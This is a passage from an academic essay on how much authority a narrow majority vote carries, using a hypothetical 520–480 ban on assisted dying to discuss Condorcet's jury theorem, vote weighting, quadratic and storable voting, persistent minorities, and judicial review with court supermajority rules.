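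Suppose fear of abuse makes p₁ 0.55 and p₀ only 0.51. The ban should then get about 550 votes if it is right and about 490 if it is wrong. A vote of 520 to 480 is halfway between these, so it is not evidence for either side. With the same p₁ and p₀, a vote of 40 to 0 has the same margin but would give odds of about 100 to 1 for the ban. A vote of 5,020 to 4,980 would be strong evidence against it, because the ban should get about 5,500 votes if it is right and 4,900 if it is wrong, and 5,020 is much closer to 4,900.

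If habit instead gives the existing service the advantage, so that p₁ is 0.51 and p₀ is 0.55, the ban should get about 510 votes if it is right and 450 if it is wrong. A count of 520 then gives odds of about 15,000 to 1 that the ban is right. Swapping two values that differ by four percentage points has turned the same count from no evidence either way into near-certain evidence for the ban. Nobody can measure public bias about assisted dying that finely, so a narrow majority that seems to show which side is right may reflect only a slight bias among the voters.

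If competence is asymmetrical, the winners' share of the vote affects how likely they are to be right, but the share alone does not measure their reliability. In *What is special about the proportion?*, List (2003) looked for conditions under which a 52% majority would be equally good evidence in a group of any size. He found that, with symmetrical competence, people would have to become less competent as the group grew, at exactly the rate that cancels the benefit of extra votes. The Condorcet jury theorem would then be false. He also shows that, in Condorcet's model, a jury that wants a fixed degree of confidence should require a fixed margin of votes, though voting rules with a built-in standard of proof usually specify a share.

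### Whether votes can track a moral answer

All these calculations assume that there is a correct answer about assisted dying for votes to track. There is a correct answer about whether a defendant committed a crime, but List doubts that every political question has one, and suggests that people with different political values may disagree about a constitutional amendment without any independent truth about who is correct.

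Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. On their view, the 520 and the 480 disagree about such a fact, and a vote can be evidence of it if people are at all sensitive to moral reasons. David Estlund thinks a weaker commitment is enough. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he explains that by moral truth he means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Most people who argue about assisted dying accept at least that much, or they would not call each other mistaken.

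But even if a question has a right answer, voters may be no better than chance at finding it. New evidence sometimes reveals that a jury convicted an innocent person, and enough such cases would show how reliable juries are. Estlund's objection, as Hawthorne reports it, is that nobody can check voters' competence this way without already knowing the answers. Hawthorne replies that competence matters whether or not anyone can measure it, and that a society less divided by party could learn a good deal from its record by trying out policies and comparing the results with other countries'. The second reply is plausible for the practical questions that divide the 1,000, such as how often relatives put pressure on patients, but no policy trial could show whether it is wrong in principle to help a person die.

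Some anti-realists deny that there is any fact of that kind. If a vote for the ban expresses an attitude towards helping people die, and such attitudes are neither correct nor incorrect, then p has no meaning and the count shows only how many people have the attitude. Other anti-realists, called constructivists, think that moral truths exist but that people in some sense make them, for instance through the standards a society shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constructivism is compatible with jury theorems as long as the answer exists before the vote. If the vote itself created the answer, the majority would be right by definition, whatever the margin. A constructivist can therefore treat the 520–480 vote as evidence of what the shared standards imply, but she should also consider that the vote may be so evenly split because those standards do not settle the matter.

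The voters may not even be answering the same question. Some of the 520 may think assisted dying is always wrong, while others may have no objection in principle but doubt that this health service can run it safely. Their combined majority for the ban is therefore not evidence for either belief. Votes cast for such different reasons could support little more than the conclusion that the service should stop, all things considered.

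### Estlund on reliable procedures

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund criticises Jean-Jacques Rousseau for making the authority of a vote depend on persuading the losers that they were wrong. In *The Social Contract*, a citizen who loses a properly conducted vote learns that she was mistaken about the general will, the common good that the laws should express. Estlund objects that the citizen has no better grounds for trusting the voters' competence than for trusting her own moral judgement. If she is confident that the ban is wrong, she can reasonably take the result as a sign that the voters judged badly.

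Estlund doubts that even a high probability of being correct would be enough reason to defer. Imagine a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement, and suppose you know that 999 of the statements are true. You have no firm view on physician-assisted suicide, and you draw a card that says it is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks it is not clear that you now have a very good reason to accept the statement, although you grant that it is almost certainly correct. This is hard to accept completely, because someone who drew the card and then voted to ban the practice would be acting against what she herself thought almost certain. But the card gives her no understanding of *why* the practice is sometimes permissible, and without that she may reasonably hesitate to call the judgement her own. Estlund's argument needs only the claim that reasonable people could refuse to defer.

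Estlund's alternative, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, bases authority on the general reliability of the procedure. He compares it to a jury trial. Evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent, and Estlund thinks a verdict would have little moral force if they did not. He requires a democratic procedure to do better than chance and better than any other procedure that all reasonable people could accept. The doctor's reason to comply therefore does not depend on the ban being right, or even probably right given the margin.

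Estlund relies on public discussion, rather than on Condorcet, to show that democracy is reliable. He suggests that discussion might work well enough if everyone may take part, people judge arguments fairly whoever makes them, and the participants have varied experience of life. He also supposes that they share a conception of justice and address it sincerely. People who disagree about assisted dying may not share one, or not enough of one to decide the question. His case for reliability is therefore less secure for contested values than for something like the design of a pension scheme.

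The margin has no formal role in this theory. Estlund notes that it is not strictly part of the outcome, because it does not affect which option wins, but he acknowledges that it can be very important. If the procedure is reliable enough, a ban passed by 520 to 480 has the same authority as one passed by 900 to 100.

The doctor knows how close this vote was, so it is fair to ask why she should go by the procedure's average record. In Condorcet's model, if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time overall, but only 51% of the time when it wins by a single vote. A randomly drawn ballot would also be right 51% of the time. So if majority rule has authority because it is more reliable than a lottery, it loses that advantage in the closest cases.

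Estlund could answer that a procedure settles little if people may decide afterwards which of its results are reliable. A jailer who released every prisoner whose trial he thought was close would be replacing the court's judgement with his own. This is a good reply to a doctor who discounts the vote because she finds the winning arguments weak. It is less convincing against someone who discounts the vote because the margin was narrow, since the margin is a public number that both sides can read in the same way and could have agreed to take into account before the vote.

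## Strength of feeling and permanent minorities

A vote count gives the same weight to someone who slightly prefers the ban on assisted dying and to a patient who hoped to use the service next month. The political scientist Robert Dahl set out this intensity problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In his hardest case, a bare majority mildly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Dahl thought that people who accept majority rule when both sides care roughly equally might find it intolerable here. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his remark that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

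Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of them don't much mind, but Mr Smith is tired and badly wants to stay in and talk. Letting him have his way seems kind and sensible. Kendall and Carey deny that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense, but they worry that a group that ignores such preferences loses cooperation it needs. A more direct reason for counting intensity is that outvoting people who care a great deal may do more harm than the majority's victory does good.

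### How little extra the losers need to have at stake

A person's stake is the amount by which she would be worse off if her side lost. If overall welfare is what counts, the ban is the worse choice whenever the 480 lose more in total than the 520 gain. That happens when the average stake among the 480 is more than about 8% higher than the average among the 520 (520/480 ≈ 1.08). In Slovenia's referendum, the minority's average stake would have had to be about 15% higher than the majority's. After a vote of 900 to 100, it would have to be more than nine times as high.

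A few people with much more at stake can make up an 8% difference. Suppose everyone has one unit at stake, except for some patients among the 480 who have ten each. Five such patients are enough, since the minority's total is then 475 + 50 = 525, against 520 for the majority. In the vote of 900 to 100, it would take 89. But the same calculation can also favor the ban. If five of the 520 are frail people whose relatives might press them to die, and they also have ten units each at stake, the majority's total rises to 565 and the ban is better again. When a vote is as close as 520 to 480, the count is almost no guide to which policy is better for people overall.

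Dahl doubted that any voting rule or constitution could solve the problem. According to old student notes, Wikisum's *Dahl*, he thought that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate did so. The Senate gives extra power to people in small states, who aren't necessarily the ones who care most. Later theorists have tried to make the vote itself take account of people's stakes.

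### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that, instead of being equal, "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They accept equal votes in general elections, where everyone has roughly the same amount at stake. Where stakes are very unequal, they think an equal vote is disrespectful because it lets people whom the decision barely affects overrule those with the most to lose. On this view, the argument from equality counts against simple majority rule in such cases.

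They also prove that if each vote has a weight equal to the voter's stake, and everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the option that is better overall always wins. This is because the winning side has the greater total weight, so its members gain more than the losers lose. The theorem also allows extra weight for people who are badly off. A person's stake in a choice between x and y is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I measures how well she fares under each option and f rises more slowly as people become better off. If f is the square root, an improvement in I from 1 to 4 counts as much as one from 16 to 25.

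Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even if officials can measure stakes precisely, because officials can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she needs. They can tell from a terminal diagnosis that a patient has a great deal at stake in a vote on assisted dying, but some patients want the option and others fear it. Low turnout can have a similar effect to weighting. A 40% minority that cares enough to vote in full will win if more than a third of the other 60% stay at home.

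The theorem assumes that people vote for what is good for them, and on moral questions they often don't. Kendall and Carey describe a man who longs to take his month's pay and disappear, but goes home to his family out of duty. Similarly, a dying woman might badly want the option of an assisted death and still vote for the ban, because she thinks it wrong for a health service to offer it. She has a large stake in the option she votes against, so giving her vote extra weight would make the outcome worse for her.

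People also disagree about what counts as a stake. Imagine a healthy man with no sick relatives who cares about the ban more than anything else in politics, because he believes the service is killing people. If his concern counts as a stake, he gets extra power over how strangers die because he cares so much about what they do. If it doesn't count, patients get far more votes than he does, and the rule treats assisted dying as mainly the patient's own business, which he denies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feeling is not enough to justify extra power and that a theory of justice should determine the stakes. They acknowledge that conflicting views about interests and justice pose a difficulty.

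Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that people disagree about justice, and that a rule that weights votes by one theory of it takes a decision away from citizens who ought to make it together. They would instead weight votes by how far a decision affects each person's interests, including how important those interests are to her. They would first exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. But on assisted dying each side could accuse the other of wanting something harmful, so the 1,000 would also disagree about which interests to exclude. Weighted votes are easier to defend in a vote on a new bypass, because everyone can see whose gardens it would run through.

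### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets voters show how much is at stake for them, so nobody else has to assess it. Each person can buy as many votes as she likes, and pays the square of that number in credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. What it is worth depends on how much she cares about winning and how likely one more vote is to change the result.

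Suppose Ann wants the health service to keep providing assisted dying, while Ben and Cal mildly prefer that it stop. Under simple majority rule, Ann loses two to one.

| Voter | Option | What each extra vote is worth | Votes bought | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Continue | 6 credits | 3 | 9 credits |
| Ben | Stop | 2 credits | 1 | 1 credit |
| Cal | Stop | 2 credits | 1 | 1 credit |

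Ann cares three times as much as either of the others, buys three times as many votes, and wins by three to two. If every vote had the same price, anyone who valued a vote above that price would keep buying until her money ran out, and the number she bought would depend more on her wealth than on how much she cared. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by the mathematician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl, explains that only a quadratic price makes purchases proportional to values, provided an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result for every voter. They show that this condition does not hold when everyone votes strategically, but the system still becomes efficient as the group grows.

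Efficiency here means the greatest total value, measured by what people will pay. If the credits are pounds, rich people will pay more than others even when they care no more about the outcome. Suppose Ben cares no more about the ban than before but is now rich enough to value each extra vote at £8. He buys four votes, and Ann loses by five to three. Lalley and Weyl set aside such questions of distribution, but that is hard to do when the vote is about how poor patients may die.

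Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits to spend across several questions removes the advantage of wealth. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested quadratic voting and a related system, storable votes, on two samples of California residents, using four proposals prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Both systems produced some minority victories, raised estimated welfare compared with majority voting, and reduced inequality in how well people did. The results are encouraging, but the samples were not deciding what would become law. Equal budgets also mean that a voter's credits show only how much she cares about assisted dying compared with the other questions on the ballot. Someone who cares a great deal about every question has no more to spend than someone who is mildly interested in all of them.

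*Identifying Intense Preferences*, an article on how the law could detect strong preferences, warns that people may also exaggerate how strongly they feel to get a better result. Charging for votes discourages individuals from doing this, but it is much less effective against organised groups. Ten votes cost 100 credits if one person buys them and only 10 if ten people buy one each. A campaign with money could therefore pay many indifferent people to cast a vote or two each, at a fraction of what it would cost its own members to buy the same number.

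Even honest bids can reflect moral conviction rather than anything the voter stands to lose. The healthy man who thinks the service is killing people may spend all his credits on the ban, and so may thousands like him. Quadratic voting counts their credits the same as a patient's. Someone who sees voting as a way to satisfy preferences may accept that. But if a vote is a judgement about what the service ought to do, certainty is poor evidence of being right, and it is hard to see why more certain voters should have more say.

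### Holding out for a result

Strength of opinion can also affect the result when nobody buys or weights votes. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek 2012) models a committee that keeps voting between options A and B until one of them reaches a required supermajority. Its motivating example is papal elections, in which cardinals vote until someone has two-thirds. In the model, all members know how strongly the others feel, delay harms them all, and each would eventually accept the option she likes less rather than wait another round.

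Suppose there are nine members and either option needs six votes, so any four members can block a decision. Five prefer A, with strengths of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and four prefer B, with strengths of 8, 7, 5 and 3. Kwiek proves that the result depends on the fourth-strongest supporter on each side, because four is the number needed to block. That supporter's strength is 1 for A and 3 for B, so B wins, although A would have won under simple majority rule. If the deadlock went on long enough, all five supporters of A would rather give in than continue, while the four supporters of B would still be holding out. Everyone can foresee this, so the committee chooses B in the first round.

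Kwiek then asks which threshold gives the best results on average if a large committee must choose it before its members know what they will want. On his assumptions, simple majority rule does better than unanimity, but some threshold in between usually does better than both. If members' strengths of preference are spread evenly between a maximum in favour of A and an equal maximum in favour of B, the best threshold is two-thirds. If all members have preferences of about equal strength, simple majority rule is best. The more the committee tends to consist of many nearly indifferent members and a few who care intensely, the higher the best threshold. In a large committee, unanimity is no better than tossing a coin, because the result depends only on the most extreme member on each side, and these two members' preferences are a very poor guide to the average.

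The model doesn't fit the health service vote well. It assumes that everyone prefers either option to continued deadlock, but a deadlock over the ban leaves the existing service running, which is what the 480 want, so they could wait forever. Kwiek's welfare results also assume that people who care more can hold out longer, but terminally ill patients may care more than anyone and have the least time to wait.

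### Groups that always lose

People who lose one vote, even one they care about intensely, may win the next. A persistent minority loses on most questions because the same people keep voting together against it. Someone with a 48% chance of winning each of ten independent votes can expect to win about five, and has about a 0.14% chance (0.52¹⁰) of losing all ten. But if a fixed bloc of 480 voters faces a fixed bloc of 520, the 480 are certain to lose all ten, even though each result is close and everyone has an equal vote.

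The last part of the definition matters, because people can lose often without being a persistent minority. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) gives an example with five voters and three questions. Two voters are in the majority on all three questions, and each of the other three is in the majority on only one, different for each voter. Three of the five voters therefore lose on most questions, but no bloc is defeating them, since each of them helps to defeat the other two on one question.

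On Miller's account, much also depends on whether the same people lose each vote. Suppose the 1,000 vote 520 to 480 on assisted dying and 520 to 480 on school funding. If people's views on the two are unrelated, about 270 people win both votes, 230 lose both and 500 win one and lose one. If the same people win each time, 480 lose both. When views are unrelated, the winners on assisted dying have reason to treat the losers considerately, since they will need some of those losers as allies on school funding.

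Thomas Christiano defends majority rule on the grounds that an equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as equals, and he argues that persistent minorities undermine democracy's authority on the same grounds. People also have an interest in correcting others' biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them, and everyone can see that a group that never wins can do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that democracy then loses authority, at least over that minority. It distinguishes this from majority tyranny, since the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well. Indigenous peoples in developed countries, for example, may keep losing to a majority whose idea of good treatment they don't share.

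Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, attributes the problem to unequal political power. Such power comes partly from numbers, so people who can count on many others to vote with them have more of it than people who can't, even if every ballot counts the same. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the legal scholar Lani Guinier describes showing her young son a magazine puzzle in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. The expected answer was tag, but he said they would play tag first and then hide-and-seek. Guinier thought majority rule was fair when majorities shift and people in effect take turns, but that a fixed majority has no claim to all of the power.

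A majoritarian can reply that some groups deserve to keep losing, such as people who want to take the vote away from their neighbours. Christiano can agree, because his principle of public equality rules out such demands anyway. It is harder to say how often a group with reasonable aims should win. A sect of thirty among the 1,000 would lose almost every vote in which its aims were unusual, but it seems too much to conclude that no law binds its members. One possible standard is winning in proportion to numbers, which would give the 480 nearly half of all decisions but the sect only 3%.

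The majoritarian can also say that a minority of 48% is much better placed than one of 10%, because it needs to win over only twenty-one people. That is true if the two sides are divided by opinion. If they are divided by religion or ethnicity, twenty-one converts may be as hard to find as four hundred, and the majority has little need to seek the minority's support. The doctor deciding whether to comply with the ban therefore has to consider other votes too. If the same 520 people have also outvoted her side on abortion, contraception and religious schooling, she has a stronger complaint than the margin alone would give her.

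Taking turns is easy with games, but a health service can't sensibly provide assisted dying in alternate years, so the turns would have to be spread across different questions. Guinier favoured cumulative voting, which lets voters filling several seats give more than one of their votes to the same candidate. The 480 could be sure of winning two of five seats by concentrating their votes. But if the council then divides three to two on every question, their representatives will lose every time.

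Storable votes apply the idea to the decisions themselves. Each person gets a stock of votes to spread over several questions as she likes. The table shows how much each of three decisions matters to members of two fixed blocs, in an example from *Minorities and Storable Votes*. The larger bloc wants to pass all three proposals and the smaller one wants to reject them.

| Proposal | Value of winning to each of the 520 | Value of winning to each of the 480 |
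|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 3 |

With bloc sizes of 520 and 480, simple majority rule gives each member of the majority 6 and each member of the minority nothing, a total of 3,120. If everyone instead gets three votes, and the 480 put all of theirs on the third proposal while the 520 spread theirs evenly, the minority wins that proposal by 1,440 to 520. Each member of the majority drops to 5, each member of the minority rises to 3, and the total rises to 4,040. The majority could prevent this only by putting nearly all its votes on the proposal it cares about least, and it could then lose one of the others if the minority guessed its plan. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) conclude that the minority usually wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, and their experiments matched the theory. This helps a minority with priorities of its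 own, but it would help less on assisted dying, where both blocs might cast all their votes and the 520 would win again.

### Exempting people who object

Another remedy leaves the majority's decision in place but excuses some of the losers from acting on it. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has to participate in an abortion against their conscience unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health. If the 1,000 had voted to keep assisted dying, a similar exemption would have spared objecting doctors the worst part of losing, having to help someone die.

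The scope of conscience exemptions is disputed. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the exemption in the Abortion Act covers hands-on involvement but not the more remote supervisory work two Glasgow midwives objected to. In Ontario, some doctors argued that even referring a patient for assisted dying made them complicit, but in 2019 the province's Court of Appeal upheld a rule requiring an effective referral. Without such rules, exemptions can shift the burden to patients. In Italy, where well over half of gynaecologists have registered as objectors to abortion, women in some areas must travel to find a doctor who will perform one.

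Exemptions also do not help people who object to what others do. The man who believes the service is killing people wants more than to be excused from taking part, and a doctor's right to withdraw does not protect a frail patient who fears her relatives.

Exemptions help the losers of the actual vote even less. A doctor who believes she has a duty to help dying patients needs permission to act, and giving it to every doctor who agrees with her would largely restore the service the 520 voted to stop. Exempting her patients from the ban would not help them, because they need somebody else to act. If private clinics may still provide assisted dying, patients who can pay and travel will go there, and the ban will mainly affect those too poor or too ill to do so.

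## Rights, courts and the limits of majority authority

Weighted votes, turn-taking and exemptions are all meant to make the outcome fairer to the losers without denying that the majority may decide. Another view is that some questions lie outside a majority's authority, whatever the margin. A dying patient might object that the 520 who voted for the ban had no authority to decide how she dies, because that is her own affair. If she has a right to choose, they would have been no more entitled to impose the ban after winning by 900 to 100.

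### Questions a majority may not settle

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Freedom's Law* (1996) that a vote can bind a person only if the community holding it treats her as an equal member. If the people of the next town voted on how you should die, you would not feel bound by the result, however large the majority. Dworkin set three conditions for membership beyond living in the community. A member must have a part in collective decisions, including a vote and the freedom to speak. She must have a stake in them, which means that others show the same concern for her interests as for anyone else's. She must also have independence, the freedom to judge for herself what makes a life good. On his view, a majority that denies her any of these has no democratic claim on her obedience, so a court that overrules it does not make the community less democratic.

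The independence condition bears most directly on assisted dying. Dworkin and five other philosophers submitted a brief in two cases that the US Supreme Court decided in 1997, arguing that competent patients have a constitutional right to make such choices for themselves. The court unanimously upheld the state bans. Even someone who agrees with the brief might hesitate to apply its argument to the health service, because the 1,000 were deciding what a public service would do with its staff, and a right to make one's own choice does not obviously include a right to other people's help to carry it out.

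Thomas Christiano argues that public equality both gives democratic decisions their authority and limits it. A majority that votes to take away other people's votes or basic liberties destroys that equality, and the losers then have no duty to comply. If the 1,000 voted to refuse pain relief to patients of one religion, everyone could see that the decision treated those patients as inferiors, and even a margin of 800 would not give it authority. The ban on assisted dying is different, because it applies to everybody and people who take equality seriously voted on both sides. Under Christiano's argument, the ban is probably within the majority's authority, unless the 480 are a persistent minority.

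### Disagreement about rights

*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) starts from the fact that people disagree about rights as much as about anything else. The patient says she has a right to choose her death. Many of the 520 say frail people have a right not to live under pressure to die. Telling the majority to respect rights doesn't help until somebody has decided which of these rights exist and what they require.

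In a system of strong judicial review, judges make the final decision. They can refuse to apply a statute that they think violates rights, or change its effect, and their ruling can leave the statute on the books but no longer applied. When they disagree, they vote. Dworkin supported judicial review, but Waldron quotes his admission that the judges' "insight into these great issues is not spectacularly special".

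Waldron denies that courts have a clearly better record on rights than legislatures. American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalised abortion, legalised sex between consenting men and abolished the death penalty without any court forcing it to. Waldron also thinks judges spend much of their effort on precedent and the wording of texts, although the public disagrees about the moral question itself. He finds the comparison of results inconclusive, so he argues mainly that judicial review is an unfair procedure because it gives a few unelected people the last word.

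Waldron's later essay *Five to Four* gives the example of a campaign finance law that the US House of Representatives passed by 240 votes to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down part of it by 5 to 4. The winning share was about 56% in both the House and the Court. Waldron concludes that judicial review keeps majority rule but changes whose votes count.

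Waldron assumes that elected institutions and courts both work reasonably well, that most people take rights seriously, and that they disagree in good faith about what rights there are. His argument does not apply if a legislature excludes part of the population, or if most citizens are indifferent to what happens to a minority. Waldron accepts that some countries may need judicial review to protect people from prejudice about sex, race or religion. But judges may share the prejudice, so a legislature's failure is not by itself a reason to trust them. He considers the Supreme Court's 1857 decision in *Dred Scott*, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens, to be tyrannical.

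Waldron also distinguishes losing a vote from being harmed by the result. A judge who dissents from a ruling on abortion has lost, but is not being tyrannised. Most of the 480 are in the same position. The dying patients among them are worse off, since they have lost both the vote and a choice they wanted. Waldron replies that even this need not be tyranny, because the disadvantage may be fair, or its fairness may be what people disagree about. His reply is persuasive for assisted dying, but it would be a poor answer to the patients refused pain relief because of their religion. A society that could pass such a vote would hardly meet his assumption that people take rights seriously.

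Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that a society need not choose between legislatures and courts. He argues that failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too generously, so both institutions should be able to block laws that might violate rights. This works well when only one side has a right at stake, as when the police want to search homes without a warrant, but less well for the health service. A court could veto the ban to protect dying patients or equally veto the old policy to protect frail ones, but the service must follow one policy or the other, and extra vetoes do not show which is right.

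### Why five judges outvote four

It seems odd that a court meant to protect people from majorities can decide a case by a bare majority of its own judges. Dworkin saw no inconsistency. A court can check a legislature, but no higher court can check the highest one, so it must settle its own disagreements somehow. Waldron grants this but points out that it gives no positive reason for settling them by majority vote. He tests three reasons that people give for majority rule elsewhere.

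Efficiency is the most common justification for letting a majority of judges decide, but his coin toss example again shows that it cannot be the only one, because a coin toss is also efficient. He still sees some merit in the argument. The law needs both stability and room for correction. A majority decision is more stable than a coin toss, yet a later court can reverse it without needing a larger majority. But other procedures might combine stability and correction equally well, and losers who regard a ruling as an abomination need a better reason to accept it.

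Majorities might instead be more likely to be correct. Judges are experts, and if four experts out of five agree, we naturally suspect that the fifth is mistaken. Waldron doubts that this reasoning holds for a five-to-four split. Condorcet's formula supports his doubt more strongly than he suggests. In the table, each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the judges are independent, and both answers are equally likely at the start.

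| Split among the judges | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2, 4–3 or 5–4 | 1 | 60% |
| 4–1, 5–2 or 6–3 | 3 | 77% |
| 5–0 or 7–2 | 5 | 88% |
| 9–0 | 9 | 97% |

A court of nine judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 73% of the time overall, but a five-to-four decision is exactly as reliable as one judge sitting alone. Waldron's own objection is that the losers won't accept the 60% assumption. His liberal friends think at least four of the justices will reliably get important questions wrong, and his conservative friends think the same of a different four. Because the theorem assumes competent judges, it cannot reconcile people to a decision by judges they think are incompetent.

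Equality is the strongest argument for majority rule among citizens, but it does not clearly justify majority voting among judges. Citizens have a claim to an equal say because they all have to live with the result. Judges decide for hundreds of millions of other people, and giving senior judges two votes would not deny their colleagues' basic rights. Waldron looks for an indirect connection. Elected presidents appoint the justices, so discounting one justice's vote would slight the people who elected the president who chose her. He concedes that this is "pretty indirect". The legal scholar Rick Hills more promisingly suggests that judges are equals because each of them speaks for the law. That is a reason to defer to each judge, but it is hard to see how it justifies following five of the nine when they disagree.

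Leonid Sirota's *In Defence of Judicial Majorities* (2015) argues against Waldron that the equality that matters in most lawsuits is equality between the parties. If two neighbours dispute a contract, it is plainly unfair to require one to persuade six judges and the other only four. Judges who must reach wider agreement may also manage it only by writing opinions too vague or too narrow to guide anyone, and a final court that fails to reach it has nowhere to send the case. Sirota adds that distrust among the losers does not make a ruling illegitimate, since Waldron himself tells outvoted citizens to accept laws they think unjust.

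This is a convincing defence of simple majorities in ordinary cases. Sirota concedes that it may not apply to rights cases, in which one party is a government defending a law that elected representatives passed. In those cases, there may be good reason to favour one side.

### Courts that need more than a bare majority

In *A core case for supermajority rules in constitutional adjudication*, Caviedes (2022) argues that constitutional courts in well-functioning democracies should need a supermajority to strike down a law. A supermajority rule may make judges more accurate, partly because they have to persuade more of their colleagues, and may improve a court's reputation by showing that its judges broadly agree. It also puts into practice the presumption that a law is constitutional when reasonable people disagree.

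The effect of presuming that a law is constitutional can be calculated in Condorcet's model. Suppose that someone starts 60% confident that a law is constitutional, and each judge again has a 60% chance of being right. If the judges vote five to four against the law, she should think it equally likely to be constitutional or unconstitutional. A vote of six to three against it should leave her about 69% sure that it is unconstitutional.

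Caviedes also considers the objection that too many bad laws would survive. With five judges of this kind, a simple majority would wrongly strike down 32% of constitutional laws and wrongly uphold 32% of unconstitutional ones. Requiring four votes to strike down a law cuts the first figure to 9% but raises the second to 66%. The stricter rule makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 60% of the laws the court reviews are constitutional. Otherwise, its defenders must argue that wrongly striking down a law is worse than wrongly upholding one, which is the opposite of Fallon's view.

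Two American states require more than a simple majority of judges to declare a law unconstitutional. North Dakota requires four of its five judges to agree, and Nebraska requires five of seven, so both demand a margin of at least three when every judge votes. North Dakota's voters adopted their rule in 1918 at the urging of the Nonpartisan League, a farmers' party that feared judges would undo its reforms, which included a state-owned bank and flour mill (Steurer, 2025, *North Dakota Supreme Court supermajority rule rare among states*).

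In November 2025 the rule brought a near-total abortion ban back into force, after a district judge had struck it down in 2024. In *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley* (2025), three of the five judges on the North Dakota Supreme Court found the ban unconstitutionally vague about when a doctor may perform an abortion to protect a woman's life or health. One of the state's own medical experts had described a condition in which severe bleeding may begin minutes or weeks after diagnosis. Nobody can predict when it will start, and doctors then have only minutes to act. A doctor who breaks the law risks five years in prison, Dura (2025) reports in *Abortion banned again in North Dakota*. The other two judges found the law constitutional, and under the rule their view prevailed.

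Supporters of the rule can say that it made the court defer to elected representatives, who had passed the ban by large majorities. But Steurer also cites a 2024 poll in which 55% of North Dakotans opposed the ban. Deferring to a legislature does not always mean deferring to the public, and the three judges in the majority may have been closer to public opinion than the legislature was.

Kathleen Miller's *The Fifth Judge* (2015) describes a more disturbing case from Nebraska's history, in which a law required patients in a state home for people with mental disabilities to be sterilised before they could leave. In 1968, four of the seven judges found the law unconstitutional, but it stood because striking it down required five. Judges who express no view on a law can have the same effect as judges who support it. In a 2015 dispute about the Keystone XL oil pipeline, four judges found a law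 unconstitutional and the other three said only that the landowners had no standing to sue, so the law survived although no judge had found it constitutional.

The rule doesn't always change the result. The Nebraska court cited it in 2024 when it upheld a law restoring the vote to people who have completed felony sentences. But only two judges thought the law unconstitutional, according to the Federalist Society's *Nebraska Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Felon Re-Enfranchisement* (2024), so the court would have upheld it under a simple majority rule too.

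From 1912 to 1968, all but one of the judges on Ohio's supreme court had to agree, in many cases, to strike down a law. Kathleen Miller reports that several laws restricting speech stayed in force there after most of the judges had found them unconstitutional, until the US Supreme Court overturned them.

### Thirty years of a 5–4 ruling

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court reaffirmed by 5 to 4 the constitutional right to an abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb. The court had first recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), by 7 to 2. Four justices in *Casey* wanted to overrule *Roe*, leaving them one vote short of a majority. Justice Harry Blackmun's papers, opened in 2004, show that Justice Anthony Kennedy was initially on their side and switched while the case was under discussion.

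Both sides could see that the constitutional right to abortion depended on a few Supreme Court votes. *Five to Four*, published in 2014, describes abortion law as "always on a knife-edge", with each side trying to elect presidents who would appoint sympathetic justices. In 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, five of the nine justices voted to overrule *Roe* and *Casey*. Clarence Thomas, the only justice who sat in both *Casey* and *Dobbs*, voted to overrule *Roe* both times, so the law changed because the court's membership did. North Dakota passed its abortion ban less than a year after *Dobbs*.

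Neither vote is much evidence about whether the US Constitution protects abortion. In Condorcet's model, two 5–4 decisions in opposite directions cancel out if the judges are equally competent and vote independently. People on either side could accept both rulings as lawfully settling the matter for a time, but it would be strange to think that the right answer had changed between them.

A supermajority rule for the court could protect either legislatures or earlier rulings, depending on which decisions needed the extra votes. In *Casey*, the court struck down by 5 to 4 a requirement that married women notify their husbands before an abortion. That requirement would have survived if six votes had been necessary to strike down a state law. *Roe* would have survived in 2022 if six votes had been necessary to overrule an important precedent. Waldron notes that neither side in the abortion debate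 campaigns for the rule that would help it, and that both take bare majorities for granted. Anyone who proposes a higher threshold has to say whether legislatures or earlier rulings deserve protection, and that choice will usually favour one side.

### When the margin matters

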